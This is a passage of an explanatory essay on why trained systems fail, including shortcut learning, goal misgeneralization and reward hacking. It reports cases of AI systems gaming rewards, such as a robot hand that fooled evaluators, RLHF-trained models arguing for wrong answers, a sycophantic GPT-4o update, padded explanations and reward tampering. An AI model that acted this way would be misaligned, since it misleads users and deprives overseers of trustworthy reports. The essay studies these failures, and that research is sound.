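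The resemblance is weaker in capability. The CoinRun agent could still run, jump and avoid enemies after the coin had moved. It is less clear what a ruler detector can still do on a photograph without a ruler. Shah, Varma and colleagues credit it with "image feature detection", but capability by their own definition depends on whether it could quickly learn to detect tumours, and they do not report testing this. Some shortcuts may therefore be plain failures of capability. Langosco and colleagues acknowledge that the two kinds of failure are difficult to separate in supervised learning (learning from labels). The case for grouping shortcuts with CoinRun rests on the labels being correct, which they were either way.

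### A classifier with the wrong labels

Narrow data and incorrect feedback can each affect both classifiers and agents. CoinRun is an example of an agent trained on narrow data, and in a well-known medical case a classifier learned from incorrect feedback.

In the mid-1990s, a large American project tested whether machine learning could predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die, so that hospitals could admit high-risk patients and treat the others as outpatients. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) reports that one system learned the rule that patients with a history of asthma had a lower risk of dying.

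Asthmatics with pneumonia really did die less often than other patients, because hospitals usually sent them straight to intensive care and the treatment worked well. But they were at much higher risk without hospital care, and the model was supposed to help decide who should go to hospital.

The label recorded whether a patient died after the care that the patient actually received. The doctors needed to know something else:

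label: death under the usual care
target: death if the patient is sent home

For most patients, the outcome after treatment may be a tolerable guide to how much danger they were in beforehand. But asthmatics' outcomes make them look safer than they were, because doctors saw the danger and gave them the care that saved them.

The project's neural networks were its most accurate models, but the researchers decided not to use them on patients. They reasoned that if the simple rules had learned the asthma pattern, the networks surely had too, and nobody could tell what else the networks had learned. Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues trained a more readable model on the records of 14,199 patients, 1,542 of whom had died, and it learned the same pattern. It also rated chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain as lowering the risk of death, and the researchers suspect the same cause.

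More records from hospitals that send asthmatics to intensive care would only have confirmed the rule, and so would an out-of-distribution test at a new hospital with the same practice. One repair that Caruana and colleagues mention is to relabel every asthmatic in the data as having died.

Someone could still argue that the data were too narrow. Each label accurately recorded what happened, but the data lacked asthmatics whom doctors had sent home. Caruana (2022) notes in slides for a later talk that the original model is correct for actuarial use and needs repair only before anyone bases treatment on it. An insurer wants to know who will die under the usual care, and the labels are right for that purpose.

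A label is correct or incorrect only relative to a purpose, but given this project's purpose, incorrect feedback is the better description. A doctor judging whether each patient in the training data could safely have stayed at home would have disagreed with "low risk" for the asthmatics, while the loss function rewarded that answer.

There is then a real case for every combination:

| | Correct feedback, narrow data | Incorrect feedback |
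|---|---|---|
| **Learning from labels** | Wolves and huskies: the labels were right, but every wolf was in a snowy photograph | Pneumonia risk: the labels recorded deaths after treatment, and the doctors needed the risk without it |
| **Learning from rewards** | CoinRun: only the coin earned a reward, but it was always at the far right | Lego: the reward measured the height of a face that also rises when the brick turns over |

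The columns differ in how the wrong solution wins. If the feedback is correct, the intended function f* gets the best available score on the training data, so a rival g can at most tie with it:

s(g) ≤ s(f*)

If the intended rule and its rival g score equally, something other than the score, such as simplicity bias, has to explain why training ends at g. If the feedback is incorrect, g may score strictly higher. A model that rated asthmatics as high-risk would have fitted the recorded deaths less well, so the score pushed training towards the dangerous rule even without a preference for easy solutions. The Lego reward was about the same for flipping and stacking, so ease probably did matter there.

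This affects what we can infer about agents from shortcuts. The wolf classifier is good evidence that an agent with a sound reward may still learn the wrong thing from it. It is much weaker evidence about what happens when the reward is wrong. The asthma model is a better precedent for that case, although it is not an agent.

A few cases fit neither explanation. For example, Azarbal and colleagues trained a model only on honest solutions, and it gamed more tests afterwards, even on problems from the training distribution.

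### What would the evaluator have said?

Imagine two versions of CoinRun. One gives 10 points for touching the coin. The other, because of a programmer's carelessness, gives 10 points for reaching the spot beside the right-hand wall. As long as the coin lies on that spot, both versions give the same rewards and would train the same agent.

The feedback the agent received was correct both times, but the second program would give the wrong score on a level with the coin somewhere else. Shah, Varma and colleagues write mostly about the feedback on the training data, which would make both agents cases of goal misgeneralization. Langosco and colleagues ask whether the misbehaving agent scores highly on its reward, which would make the second a case of misspecification. The two definitions classify the usual examples the same way but can differ when the data are narrow and the reward is also wrong.

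Behaviour alone does not show whether the feedback was wrong either. *Q-Learning Lab* (2026), a paper about teaching reinforcement learning, describes an agent on a grid with pits. Heading for the nearest pit was the best policy only if the reward for ending in a pit was more than 7.774. With a reward of 20, the agent learned this policy in all ten runs. With a reward of 5, an insufficiently trained agent still went for the pits, which the researchers at first mistook for reward hacking.

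The question is harder with language models, because the evaluators are people. OpenAI fine-tuned InstructGPT on human preferences to be helpful, truthful and harmless. When a user asked how to steal from a grocery store without getting caught, the model replied with a paragraph of practical advice. Shah, Varma and colleagues suggest that its training may have included few harmful questions. An informative answer would then have been right nearly every time, and the model would have learned to give one even to questions it should have declined. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) repeats this as a conjecture.

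Shah, Varma and colleagues also give another explanation. During training, OpenAI told the labellers (the people who compared the model's answers) to put helpfulness above truthfulness and harmlessness. The labellers may therefore have preferred the advice on stealing, in which case the feedback was wrong.

To tell these apart, the same researchers propose asking whether the labellers would have preferred a polite refusal to the model's advice. If so, this is goal misgeneralization. If they would have preferred the advice, it is specification gaming.

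The test is clear in principle but doesn't settle this case. One of InstructGPT's developers guessed that the ratings were quite noisy, with some labellers preferring harmful answers and others not. If about half would have preferred the refusal, the feedback hardly favoured either response. Shah, Varma and colleagues conclude that it is still unclear which kind of failure this was.

They expect the question to get harder as systems become more complicated. Researchers would have to collect and analyse the ratings from training, then work out how people would have rated answers the model may never have given. Outsiders usually can't do even the first step.

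Reward tampering, in which an AI system takes control of the mechanism that computes its rewards, is also hard to classify. It looks like the most blatant kind of exploit, but Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) say in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* that it can be seen as a kind of goal misgeneralization, because the system would presumably have had no chance to tamper during training and would have earned its rewards properly. By the test of Langosco and colleagues, however, it would not be goal misgeneralization, because tampering would bring the system as much reward as possible.

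### Are narrow data a specification error too?

Defenders of the unified view can answer that this argument takes too narrow a view of what designers specify. Krakovna and colleagues use "task specification" broadly, to include "the choice of training environment" as well as the reward. Under this definition, designers who always put the coin at the far right have specified the task badly, just as the designers of the Lego reward did, and a photograph collection with no cows on beaches is a bad specification of "cow".

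Usage has shifted, even among the same people. Krakovna and three others who wrote that 2020 article also worked on the 2022 paper with Shah, which contrasts goal misgeneralization with errors in the specification. Google DeepMind's later *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) attributes misalignment to a specification that is "either incorrect (SG) or underspecified (GMG)", meaning specification gaming and goal misgeneralization. It therefore treats both as faults in the specification, but still names them separately. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* also treats them as separate routes to misalignment, and uses the coin as its example.

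Dharna and colleagues have a similar difficulty classifying cases of reward hacking. They separate flawed rewards from environments with bugs or missing constraints, but call the boundary "necessarily fuzzy" because rewards and environments specify a task together.

The reply is right that a reward function means little apart from the situations in which it applies, as the two versions of CoinRun show, and that designers are responsible for both the reward and the situations. But the two errors are still different, even if one word covers them. Langosco and colleagues improved their agent by moving coins and leaving the reward alone. Moving the Lego bricks would not have stopped the arm from flipping them, because the reward would still have favoured flipping. *Confusion around the term reward hacking* similarly notes that one could assign an implicit reward to any training process and then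 blame every undesired behaviour on misspecification, but calls this "unhelpfully broad".

The errors can also hide each other. Abdel Sadek and colleagues assume that the reward is reliable in the rare levels where the cheese is away from the corner, just as research on spurious correlations usually assumes that its labels are reliable. They admit that real reward functions may be wrong in such cases. A photograph of a cow on a beach is easy to label, but a programmer who adds unusual situations to an agent's training has to trust a reward function that was probably written with the usual ones in mind. Its mistakes may not matter until those new situations are added.

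## Who is fooled?

The evaluator was wrong when the Lego reward gave an upside-down brick a high score, whereas the network is wrong when it classifies a husky in the snow as a wolf. Developers can be mistaken too, since they mostly see a score and not how the system got it.

A system fails by its own measure when its behaviour gets a low score. The evaluator is wrong when its feedback is incorrect, though an evaluator that is a program has no beliefs and can be "fooled" only in the sense of returning the wrong number. Developers are wrong when they mistakenly think the system does the intended task.

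### The classifier that recognised hospitals

Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, trained a network on chest X-rays from Mount Sinai Hospital and the National Institutes of Health (NIH), then tested it on scans from a third hospital system, in Indiana. They measured the chance that the network ranks a random scan with pneumonia above a random scan without it, so guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect ranking scores 1. The network scored 0.931 on new scans from Mount Sinai and the NIH, and 0.815 on the Indiana scans. The Indiana data included only 39 cases of pneumonia, so the Indiana score is imprecise, but even the top of its confidence interval, 0.885, is below 0.931.

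Ranking the scans by hospital alone would have scored 0.861 on the first test. At Mount Sinai, 34.2 percent of scans had the pneumonia label, compared with 1.2 percent at the NIH. In roughly three out of four random pairs of one scan with pneumonia and one without, the scan with pneumonia comes from Mount Sinai and the other from the NIH, so knowing the hospitals is enough to rank them correctly. Knowing the hospital doesn't help when all the scans come from the same one, and there the same network scored only 0.805 (Mount Sinai) and 0.733 (NIH).

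Zech and colleagues then found that a more informative cue made the network look better on scans from the two hospitals but perform worse elsewhere. They varied how well the hospital predicted pneumonia while keeping the overall rate of pneumonia constant. When Mount Sinai and the NIH both had a rate of 5 percent, the network scored 0.739 on their scans and 0.732 on scans from Indiana. When the rates were 9.9 percent at Mount Sinai and 0.1 percent at the NIH, it scored 0.899 on their scans and 0.641 on those from Indiana.

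The evaluator was more or less right throughout, although Mount Sinai's labels counted a scan as positive if the radiologist mentioned pneumonia as a possibility, which may explain part of the gap between the hospitals. The network's weakness showed when its score fell in Indiana. A developer who saw 0.931 and expected the same score at other hospitals would have been wrong even before the Indiana test, and Zech and colleagues warn that clinicians may make this mistake.

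The researchers missed some cues themselves. A network could tell Mount Sinai's inpatient scans from its emergency scans every time. The researchers didn't notice that the emergency department's scans had black and white reversed until they looked through the images by hand.

### Clever Hans

Hans was a horse in early twentieth-century Berlin who seemed able to read, do sums and name the day of the week for a given date, usually answering by tapping a hoof. His owner, a mathematics teacher called Wilhelm von Osten, had taught him for years and sincerely believed the horse could think.

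In *Clever Hans* (1911), the psychologist Oskar Pfungst describes how he tested this. Hans had to tap the numbers on a series of cards. He got 98 percent right when the questioner knew the number and 8 percent when nobody present did. In another series, Hans wore large blinders. He answered 89 percent of questions correctly when he could see the questioner and 6 percent when he couldn't.

After asking a question, people leaned forward slightly, and Hans started to tap. When he reached the number they expected, they jerked their heads up very slightly, and he stopped. They did not know they were doing this. Pfungst noticed the movement in himself only after he had seen it in von Osten.

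Pfungst thinks Hans learned this through rewards. Von Osten would ask for three taps, bend down to watch, and straighten up at the third. Sometimes the movement startled Hans into stopping, and he got a piece of bread or carrot only when that happened. The wooden pins, counting balls and spoken words in the lessons kept changing, but the movement was always there. As Hans improved, von Osten became less tense and the movement shrank until hardly anyone could see it.

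Von Osten was both evaluator and developer. He could usually tell whether Hans had given the correct number, but he was always wrong about how Hans had found it. Hans failed only when the questioner didn't know the answer, was out of sight or moved at the wrong moment. Von Osten blamed these failures on the horse's stubbornness. He had noticed that if he told Hans to count to seven and stood up at five, Hans stopped at five, but he thought this was a whim.

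### The hand in front of the camera

Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, trained agents with a reward model that learned from people's choices between short video clips. If R₁ and R₂ are the total rewards that the model assigns to two clips, it predicts that a person will prefer the first with probability

P = e^(R₁) / (e^(R₁) + e^(R₂))

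Training adjusts the reward model until its predictions fit the choices people actually made.

OpenAI's 2017 post *Learning from human preferences* describes a simulated robot that was supposed to grasp an object but instead placed its hand between the object and the camera, so that it only appeared to grasp it. The evaluators mistook this for a grasp, and their approval taught the robot to keep doing it. The robot had no low score to learn from, and a developer watching the same clips could easily have made the same mistake.

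Christiano and colleagues' method allows for human error by assuming a 10 percent chance that a person answers at random. But random errors tend to cancel out over many comparisons, whereas everyone who looked through this camera was likely to make the same mistake. More comparisons would only have made the reward model more confident in that mistake. OpenAI instead added thick white lines to the scene, which helped evaluators judge depth.

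### Wrong answers that convince people

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) looked for a similar effect in language models. RLHF is reinforcement learning from human feedback, which usually works through a reward model. The models either chose one of two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for it, or wrote a program to solve a problem.

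They tried two reward models for the questions, one trained on people's verdicts on arguments of this kind and the other on the general preferences of visitors to a public site for comparing chatbots. For programs, the reward depended on passing the two simplest available tests, because people in a pilot study had mostly checked programs with a few simple tests.

People then judged outputs from before and after training without knowing which were which. They had three minutes to judge each answer and ten to judge each program, and could run their own tests on the programs.

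| Task and reward | Change in approval | Evaluators' error rate | Share of wrong outputs that evaluators accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, task-specific reward model | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Questions, general reward model | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programs, two simple tests | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The outputs were barely more correct than before. But *The Policy Cliff* (2025) reports that correctness fell by 1.8 points with the general reward model, and calls the result a "performance illusion".

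After training, the models invented more believable evidence and argued more consistently for wrong answers. Their faulty programs were harder to read but often passed every test the evaluators wrote. The evaluators spent slightly longer on these programs than on the earlier ones, so they had not become careless. Wen and colleagues point out that developers usually catch a bad model by checking a few outputs themselves, which may not work here because the outputs could fool developers too.

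Chandna, Fluri and Carroll later cast serious doubt on this evidence in *Is the Evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' Valid?*. They examined the code and concluded that major bugs may explain much of the result, because the bugs made the training unrealistic and very easy to exploit. When they corrected one of the experiments, they found no support for the original claims.

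Chandna and colleagues object to how Wen and colleagues trained the models. The people in the study may still have been misled as often as the table indicates, but it would be unwise to treat the figures as typical of RLHF. Chandna and colleagues do not dispute that optimising for human feedback creates an incentive to mislead people, and they say it has happened in practice.

A likely example is an update to OpenAI's GPT-4o in April 2025. When a user said they felt like both a god and a prophet, the model called this "incredibly powerful", according to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025). *Do Large Language Models Get Caught in Hofstadter-Mobius Loops?* (2026) reports that OpenAI withdrew the update because the model flattered people so much that it had become unreliable. It also cites an analysis of training data in which human evaluators tended to prefer answers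 that matched the user's beliefs. Such an evaluator can reward a false answer without noticing anything wrong.

### Does the score reveal the failure?

A shortcut eventually makes a system score badly on its own measure, while a successful exploit keeps the score high. The pneumonia classifier's score fell in Indiana, but the robot hand scored well without holding anything. The CoinRun agent and the Lego arm differ in the same way.

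Shortcuts and exploits can both mislead developers, but in different ways. Developers may wrongly assume that the classifier's score from two hospitals will hold at a third, or that a high score for the hand means a good grasp.

Some exploits are obvious to anyone who looks, as when the Lego arm flipped the brick. Wen and colleagues consider an exploit more harmful when it misleads people, because people can reject an output they recognise as bad.

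"Eventually" is also too strong for some shortcuts. Doctors treat a pneumothorax, in which air leaks into the space around the lung, by inserting a tube into the chest. Zech and colleagues note that a network may learn to detect the tube. It could then score well at many hospitals if the test scans came from patients already treated, but in an emergency department it might miss untreated patients, who most need a diagnosis.

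Exploits can fail too. The people who watched the robot hand wanted to know whether it was holding the object, so hovering had always been a failure by their standard, and white lines were enough to show them this. The Lego program had no such standard.

The hand's evaluators also relied on a cue. A hand that covers an object in a picture is often holding it, just as a scan with Mount Sinai's markings often shows pneumonia. The evaluators and the classifier each went wrong when the cue no longer predicted the target. But nobody in Indiana had arranged the scans to defeat the classifier, whereas training pushed the hand towards positions where the evaluators' cue misled them.

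Hans took a shortcut, because he relied on a cue that normally accompanied the right answer and failed when the questioner didn't know the answer. His behaviour was also an exploit, because he earned carrots without counting, which was the intended task.

Whether Hans resembles a model using a dataset shortcut or one exploiting its training signal depends on what one changes about the questioner. If the questioner doesn't know the answer, Hans gets it wrong and receives no carrot. If the questioner thinks that seven and five make thirteen, Hans would presumably tap thirteen times and receive a carrot. Both outcomes are possible because the same person supplied the cue and the reward. In the pneumonia study, hospital staff put the metal tokens on the patients but had no part in calculating the loss, so the tokens could disappear without changing how the loss was calculated.

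### Misleading people and meaning to

All four systems could give people a false idea of what they were doing, but that does not make them deceptive. *Toward a Formal Analysis of Deceptive Signaling*, by Fallis and Lewis, describes the traditional analysis, in which a deceiver intentionally causes someone to have a false belief. Fallis and Lewis point out that this rules out much deception among animals, such as fireflies and butterflies that simply evolved to mislead predators or prey.

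*Experiments with Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception* (2023) adapts the intentional definition to AI systems. Roughly, one agent deceives another if it intentionally gets the other to believe something it does not itself believe. In the paper's example, a player in a war game convinces an opponent that the player is strong, so that the opponent will not attack. The paper defines belief and intention by how an agent behaves, so the definition can in principle be applied without looking inside the system.

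Deception can also be defined by function, without reference to intentions. Krstić calls a state deceptive if and only if its function is to mislead and it does mislead. *A Functional Analysis of Human Deception* (2024) applies the same idea to people and uses function to separate deception from accidents and honest mistakes. In biology, a trait's function is roughly the effect that explains why natural selection kept it. Training also keeps some behaviours and discards others, so we can ask whether training kept a behaviour because that behaviour misled someone.

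Philosophers still disagree about the functional approach. Martínez objects in *Deception as Cooperation* that functional theories count some perfectly cooperative signalling as deceptive. *Deception as Mimicry* defends a refined version of the approach against other critics.

The pneumonia classifier is not deceptive by either definition. Training kept the classifier's reliance on the hospital because it helped predict the labels, and would have kept it even if every developer had known. Any false confidence people took from the score was a side effect.

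Hans does not meet the intentional definition if Pfungst is right that the horse "knows nothing of human purposes". The functional definition is harder to apply. Von Osten would hardly have given Hans carrots if he had understood what the horse was doing, so the habit depended on his mistake. But Pfungst remarks that only the whip would have been new to Hans in a circus trainer's methods. Such a trainer knowingly rewards animals for responding to signals, so the behaviour can earn food without misleading the trainer. Hans is at best a borderline case under this definition, and Pfungst blames von Osten's "pure self-deception".

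The robot hand meets the functional definition. Hovering earned a reward because people mistook it for grasping, and an evaluator who saw the scene correctly would have had no reason to prefer it. Krakovna and colleagues say that the agent "learned to fool the human evaluator", which accurately describes the effect. But there is no evidence that the agent intended to give anyone a false belief, or represented the evaluator at all.

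The language models are harder to classify. Wen and colleagues call the behaviour they studied "unintended sophistry", but "unintended" refers to the developers' intentions, not the model's. In the question-answering experiments, the reward models were trained on people's judgements, so a persuasive wrong answer may have earned a reward for much the same reason that it later convinced people. That comes close to the functional definition. In the programming experiments, programs earned rewards by passing two tests, and no person judged them during training. They misled the students because the students relied on similar tests, so it is less clear that misleading people was their function.

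Wen and colleagues also tried a probe, a tool for detecting signs of bad behaviour in a network's internal activity. A similar probe had almost perfectly detected flawed code from a model that researchers had deliberately trained to write it. On the programs in this study, the probe did little better than guessing. Perhaps nothing inside the model marked these programs as wrong, in which case the model could hardly have intended to pass them off as right. But the probe may have missed a signal that was there.

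## How closely must the cue or the reward track the target?

Grass predicts cows well in most photographs, and a verifier's approval usually predicts correct work, but a system that relies on either can still fail. A classifier cannot change how many of the cows in its training data stand on grass, but a policy produces the outputs that the evaluator scores, so it can destroy the correlation between approval and correct work that made the reward look sensible.

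### A cue that is right 95 percent of the time

Suppose a dataset has 1,000 images, half of cows and half of other animals, and the background matches the label in 950 of them. A rule that uses only the background gets 95 percent right. On new images where cows and other animals are equally likely to stand on grass, it gets 50 percent right, no better than guessing.

If the 50 exceptions are split evenly between cows and other animals, the correlation between background and label is 0.90. Training cannot change this correlation or remove the exceptions. The background rule gets every exception wrong, so there is always some pressure towards a better rule, though it may be too weak to produce one if the background is much easier for the network to extract.

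Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, built a dataset called Waterbirds with almost these proportions. They cut birds out of photographs and pasted them onto pictures of water or land. In the training data, 95 percent of waterbirds were on water and 95 percent of landbirds were on land. Only 56 of the 4,795 training images showed a waterbird on land.

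A standard image network got 97.3 percent of test images right, with results weighted to match the training data, but only 60.0 percent on the worst of the four combinations of bird and background. It had classified every training image correctly, so it had probably memorised many of the exceptions. When the researchers stopped training after one pass through the data, accuracy was 93.8 percent on average and 6.7 percent on the worst combination. A rule that used only the background would have scored 95 percent and 0 percent on the same two measures.

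The same thing happened with photographs of celebrities, where few of the blond people were men. The network judged hair colour correctly 94.8 percent of the time on average, but only 41.1 percent in the worst group.

The damage can also be gradual. *SpurAudio* (2026) tests systems that learn to classify sounds from a few examples. Their accuracy fell when the background noise no longer matched the class, and fell further when more of the sounds had the background of a different class.

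More variety in a cue's strength during training doesn't necessarily help a model when the cue reverses. *Target Conditioned Representation Independence (TCRI)* (2022) discusses handwritten digits whose colour predicts the right label in some sets of images and the wrong label in another. Standard methods did well on the former and badly on the latter. Adding a training set in which colour predicted the right label less reliably still left a large gap between the worst and typical accuracy, whereas adding one with the reversed pattern made the gap much smaller.

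### A verifier that is wrong 2 percent of the time

Suppose a language model writes 1,000 outputs. Twenty use a trick that the verifier wrongly accepts. The other 980 are genuine attempts, half of them right, and the verifier grades all of these correctly. Training then raises the number of outputs that use the trick to 900 out of 1,000, while half of the genuine attempts are still right.

| | Before | After |
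|---|---|---|
| Outputs that use the trick | 20 | 900 |
| Honest and right | 490 | 50 |
| Honest and wrong | 490 | 50 |
| Average reward | 0.51 | 0.95 |
| Accuracy | 0.49 | 0.05 |
| Correlation between acceptance and correctness | 0.96 | 0.05 |

The verifier initially tracked its target better than the grass did, with a correlation of 0.96 against 0.90. Its program is unchanged, and it still judges every honest attempt correctly. Its error rate rose from 2 to 90 percent because the policy now mostly produces the kind of output the verifier misjudges. There are also no exceptions to push the policy back, since the trick is rewarded every time and an honest attempt only half the time.

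This outcome is possible but not inevitable, as Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, show. Let p be the share of outputs that the verifier accepts, and q the share of accepted outputs that are tricks. If the verifier accepts every correct output, then

accuracy = p(1 − q)

Training raises p, so accuracy falls only if q grows fast enough to outweigh that increase. In a simple simulation, accuracy fell throughout when q started at 0.5, rose and then fell when q started at 0.3, and kept rising when q started at 0.1. In the example above, q starts at only 0.04, so training might well have improved the honest attempts.

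Whether q rises or falls depends on its current value and on whether the changes that make correct answers more likely than rejected ones also favour tricks. The current value matters because tricks contribute to training in proportion to their share of the accepted outputs. Other things being equal, the more tricks the policy produces, the more strongly training reinforces them.

Moya and colleagues also tested a small language model that had to replace the digits in a sequence according to rules. The verifier checked only the last two digits, and each prompt contained a hint that was right in those two places and wrong earlier. After training, the verifier accepted 99.4 percent of answers, but only 2.2 percent were correct, so the correlation between acceptance and correctness was about 0.01. The researchers had already shown the model examples of the trick, so the model did not have to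 discover it.

A developer could not have seen this in the training record. Moya and colleagues prove that the record would look the same if every accepted answer were correct, because correctness affects training only through the verifier.

### Hacking despite a positive correlation

Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, studied how the effect of a faulty reward depends on an agent's capability. They wrote nine faulty rewards for four simulations: road traffic, a city's response to COVID, insulin treatment for diabetes, and an Atari game about flying a plane along a river. They trained networks of very different sizes on each reward. Under five of the nine, more capable agents earned less true reward, and in four of those five the drop was sudden.

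In one traffic simulation, the designers wanted short journeys but rewarded a high average speed. Smaller networks let their cars merge onto the highway, which slowed the other traffic slightly. Larger networks stopped their cars on the ramp. This raised the average speed because the cars already on the highway, which greatly outnumbered those on the ramp, no longer had to slow down, but the people on the ramp were stuck. Tests on the smaller networks would not have revealed this behavior.

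Pan and colleagues tested whether such failures occur only when the proxy reward poorly matches the true one. Over 30 runs, they measured the correlation between the two for a policy from the first 1 percent of training and for the policy with the highest proxy reward. The correlation was usually positive, even in some cases of reward hacking, and was lower after training but still high. The most closely correlated pairs showed no hacking and the negatively correlated ones showed the most, so the correlation is useful as a warning, but a positive value doesn't rule out hacking.

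Pan and colleagues found a negative correlation in only one simulation, the one that rewarded speed at the ramp. Yet Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, found a clear positive correlation between speed and short journeys when cars followed a model of human driving. The comparison isn't exact, because Pan and colleagues compared whole runs while Laidlaw and colleagues compared individual moments. Still, the sign plausibly depends on who is driving. People hardly ever stop on a ramp indefinitely, so a high average speed among human drivers means that traffic is flowing.

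The other four faulty rewards did little harm. One rewarded the Atari agent for surviving without shooting, although the true reward was the game's score. Larger networks flew better, survived longer and scored more.

### Optimising a reward model too far

In these simulations a program calculated the reward. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured the same effect with reward models, which are imperfect partly because they learn from a limited number of judgements. Human judgements are expensive, so the researchers used a large "gold" reward model in place of people and treated its scores as the true reward. They trained smaller reward models on its choices and optimised a language model's answers against the smaller models' scores.

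They did this by reinforcement learning and by best-of-n sampling, in which the language model generates n answers and the one the reward model scores highest is used. Best-of-n changes which answers come out without changing the language model.

They measured the change from the original policy π₀ to the optimised policy π by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, the average logarithm of how much more likely the new policy makes its own outputs:

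K = E_π[ log( π(y | x) / π₀(y | x) ) ]

With d = √K, and with the original policy's gold score set to zero, the gold score followed these curves:

best-of-n: R(d) = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(α − β log d)

Here α mostly reflects the early gains and β the later decline. The best-of-n curve peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to zero at twice that distance, while the reinforcement learning curve returns to zero at about 2.7 times its peak distance. Beyond those zero points, the optimised answers are worse than the original ones, although the small reward model's score keeps rising. The researchers chose the best-of-n formula using data with n up to 1,000, and it then correctly predicted results up to n = 60,000.

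Larger reward models had a smaller β, and more training data also helped. Surprisingly, given the traffic results, a larger language model did not make things worse. Policies with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters peaked at almost the same distance. But Gao and colleagues compared only these two sizes, and a model that writes single answers may have fewer new strategies to discover than an agent that controls traffic.

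How far developers can safely go depends on how much data the reward model had. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, prove for a simplified model that the gain in true reward is at most about

σ √( 2 min{ K, log(pM) } )

where σ is the spread of true rewards, M is the number of comparisons in the training data, and p is now the fraction of all possible responses that are relevant to a given prompt. Once K exceeds log(pM), moving further from the original policy cannot raise this limit, and may do harm. More data raises it very slowly. Doubling the possible gain takes the fourth power of the data, for instance a rise in pM from 100 to 100 million. Experiments with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and up to 300,000 comparisons fitted the formula closely.

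### When is a reward good enough?

The strictest answer comes from Skalse and colleagues, whose idea of an unhackable proxy appeared earlier. Let J₁(π) and J₂(π) be the expected totals that a policy π earns under two rewards. The pair is hackable if there are policies π and π′ such that

J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′)

They illustrate this with a robot that should clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, all equally important. A reward for the attic alone is hackable, because cleaning only the attic earns more than cleaning both other rooms. A reward for the attic and bedroom is unhackable if the robot always cleans a fixed set of rooms.

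If the robot may act at random, that reward becomes hackable too. Cleaning only the attic, half the time, earns 0.5 on average. Always cleaning the kitchen earns nothing, although it is worth twice as much to the owner. Skalse and colleagues prove more generally that when all random policies are allowed, a pair of rewards is unhackable only if both rank every policy in the same order or one of them is constant.

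By this standard, almost every practical reward is hackable, including the verifier with a correlation of 0.96. Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that the definition is conservative. One bad pair of policies is enough to make a reward hackable, even if training would never reach that pair.

Laidlaw and colleagues instead define reward hacking relative to a base policy, such as ordinary human driving or a language model before reinforcement learning. A proxy is r-correlated if its correlation with the true reward is r > 0 over the situations and actions that the base policy produces. Reward hacking occurs when a policy optimised for an r-correlated proxy earns less true reward than the base policy.

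The condition on r excludes proxies that nobody would choose. Training on the exact opposite of the true reward, for example, would produce terrible behaviour but would not count as reward hacking. More oddly, the comparison with the base policy can exclude a model that often exploits its reward. If the model in the example used its trick on 300 outputs and got 600 of the other 700 right, its accuracy would rise from 0.49 to 0.60, so it would be excluded.

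Laidlaw and colleagues then prove a lower limit on the change in true reward:

(true gain)/σ_true ≥ (1/r) [ (proxy gain)/σ_proxy − √( (1 − r²) χ² ) ]

The two σs are the standard deviations of the rewards under the base policy. The χ² (chi-squared) divergence is another measure of how far behaviour has moved. For the example, one squares each kind of output's new share, divides by its old share, adds these up and subtracts 1:

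χ² = 0.90²/0.02 + 0.10²/0.98 − 1 ≈ 39.5

The theorem then guarantees an accuracy of at least about 0.04, and the actual accuracy is 0.05, so a correlation of 0.96 guarantees almost nothing about a policy that has moved this far.

The same formula suggests a penalty. Instead of the proxy reward alone, training should maximise

proxy reward − λ√χ², with λ = σ_proxy √(1 − r²)

so a weaker correlation calls for a stronger penalty. In the example λ is about 0.14. Starting from the original policy, replacing 1 percent of outputs with tricks, taken evenly from right and wrong honest attempts, adds 0.005 to the reward and about 0.010 to the penalty. That isn't worth it. Turning the same number of wrong answers into right ones adds 0.010 to the reward and only about 0.003 to the penalty. The trick costs more because it was rare to begin with.

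Language model developers commonly apply a KL penalty to the policy's choice of actions. Laidlaw and colleagues recommend a χ² penalty instead, because it grows much faster when a rare output becomes common. They also compare the situations a policy reaches, not just what it does in each one. In the insulin simulation, a policy that gave slightly less insulin at each step looked close to the base policy, but the patient's glucose ended up far outside the healthy range.

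They tested this on five tasks. The table shows the median true reward over five runs, where higher is better. The traffic and insulin figures are in thousands.

| Task | Base policy | No penalty | KL penalty on actions | χ² penalty on situations and actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.33 | −1.15 |
| Pandemic | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −11.17 |
| Insulin | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −47.6 |
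| Language model | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.81 | 16.94 |
| Watering tomatoes | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.33 | 9.17 |

Without a penalty, every policy did worse than the base policy. Policies trained with the χ² penalty did better than the base policy in all five tasks. But these results are for the best of several penalty strengths, and a developer who cannot measure the true reward could not choose the strength this way. Gao and colleagues found that a KL penalty only had the same effect as stopping training early, which would also prevent a collapse.

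A single correlation also leaves out what kind of mistakes the evaluator makes. In *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked*, Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues (2026) trained a language model to explain why a security program had allowed or blocked a request. They could calculate exactly which facts had mattered, so they could measure the true quality of each explanation. One faulty verifier checked that an explanation cited enough facts to settle the decision but did not penalise irrelevant ones. The model padded its explanations with irrelevant facts, and its reward reached 0.940 while true quality fell from 0.731 to 0.667.

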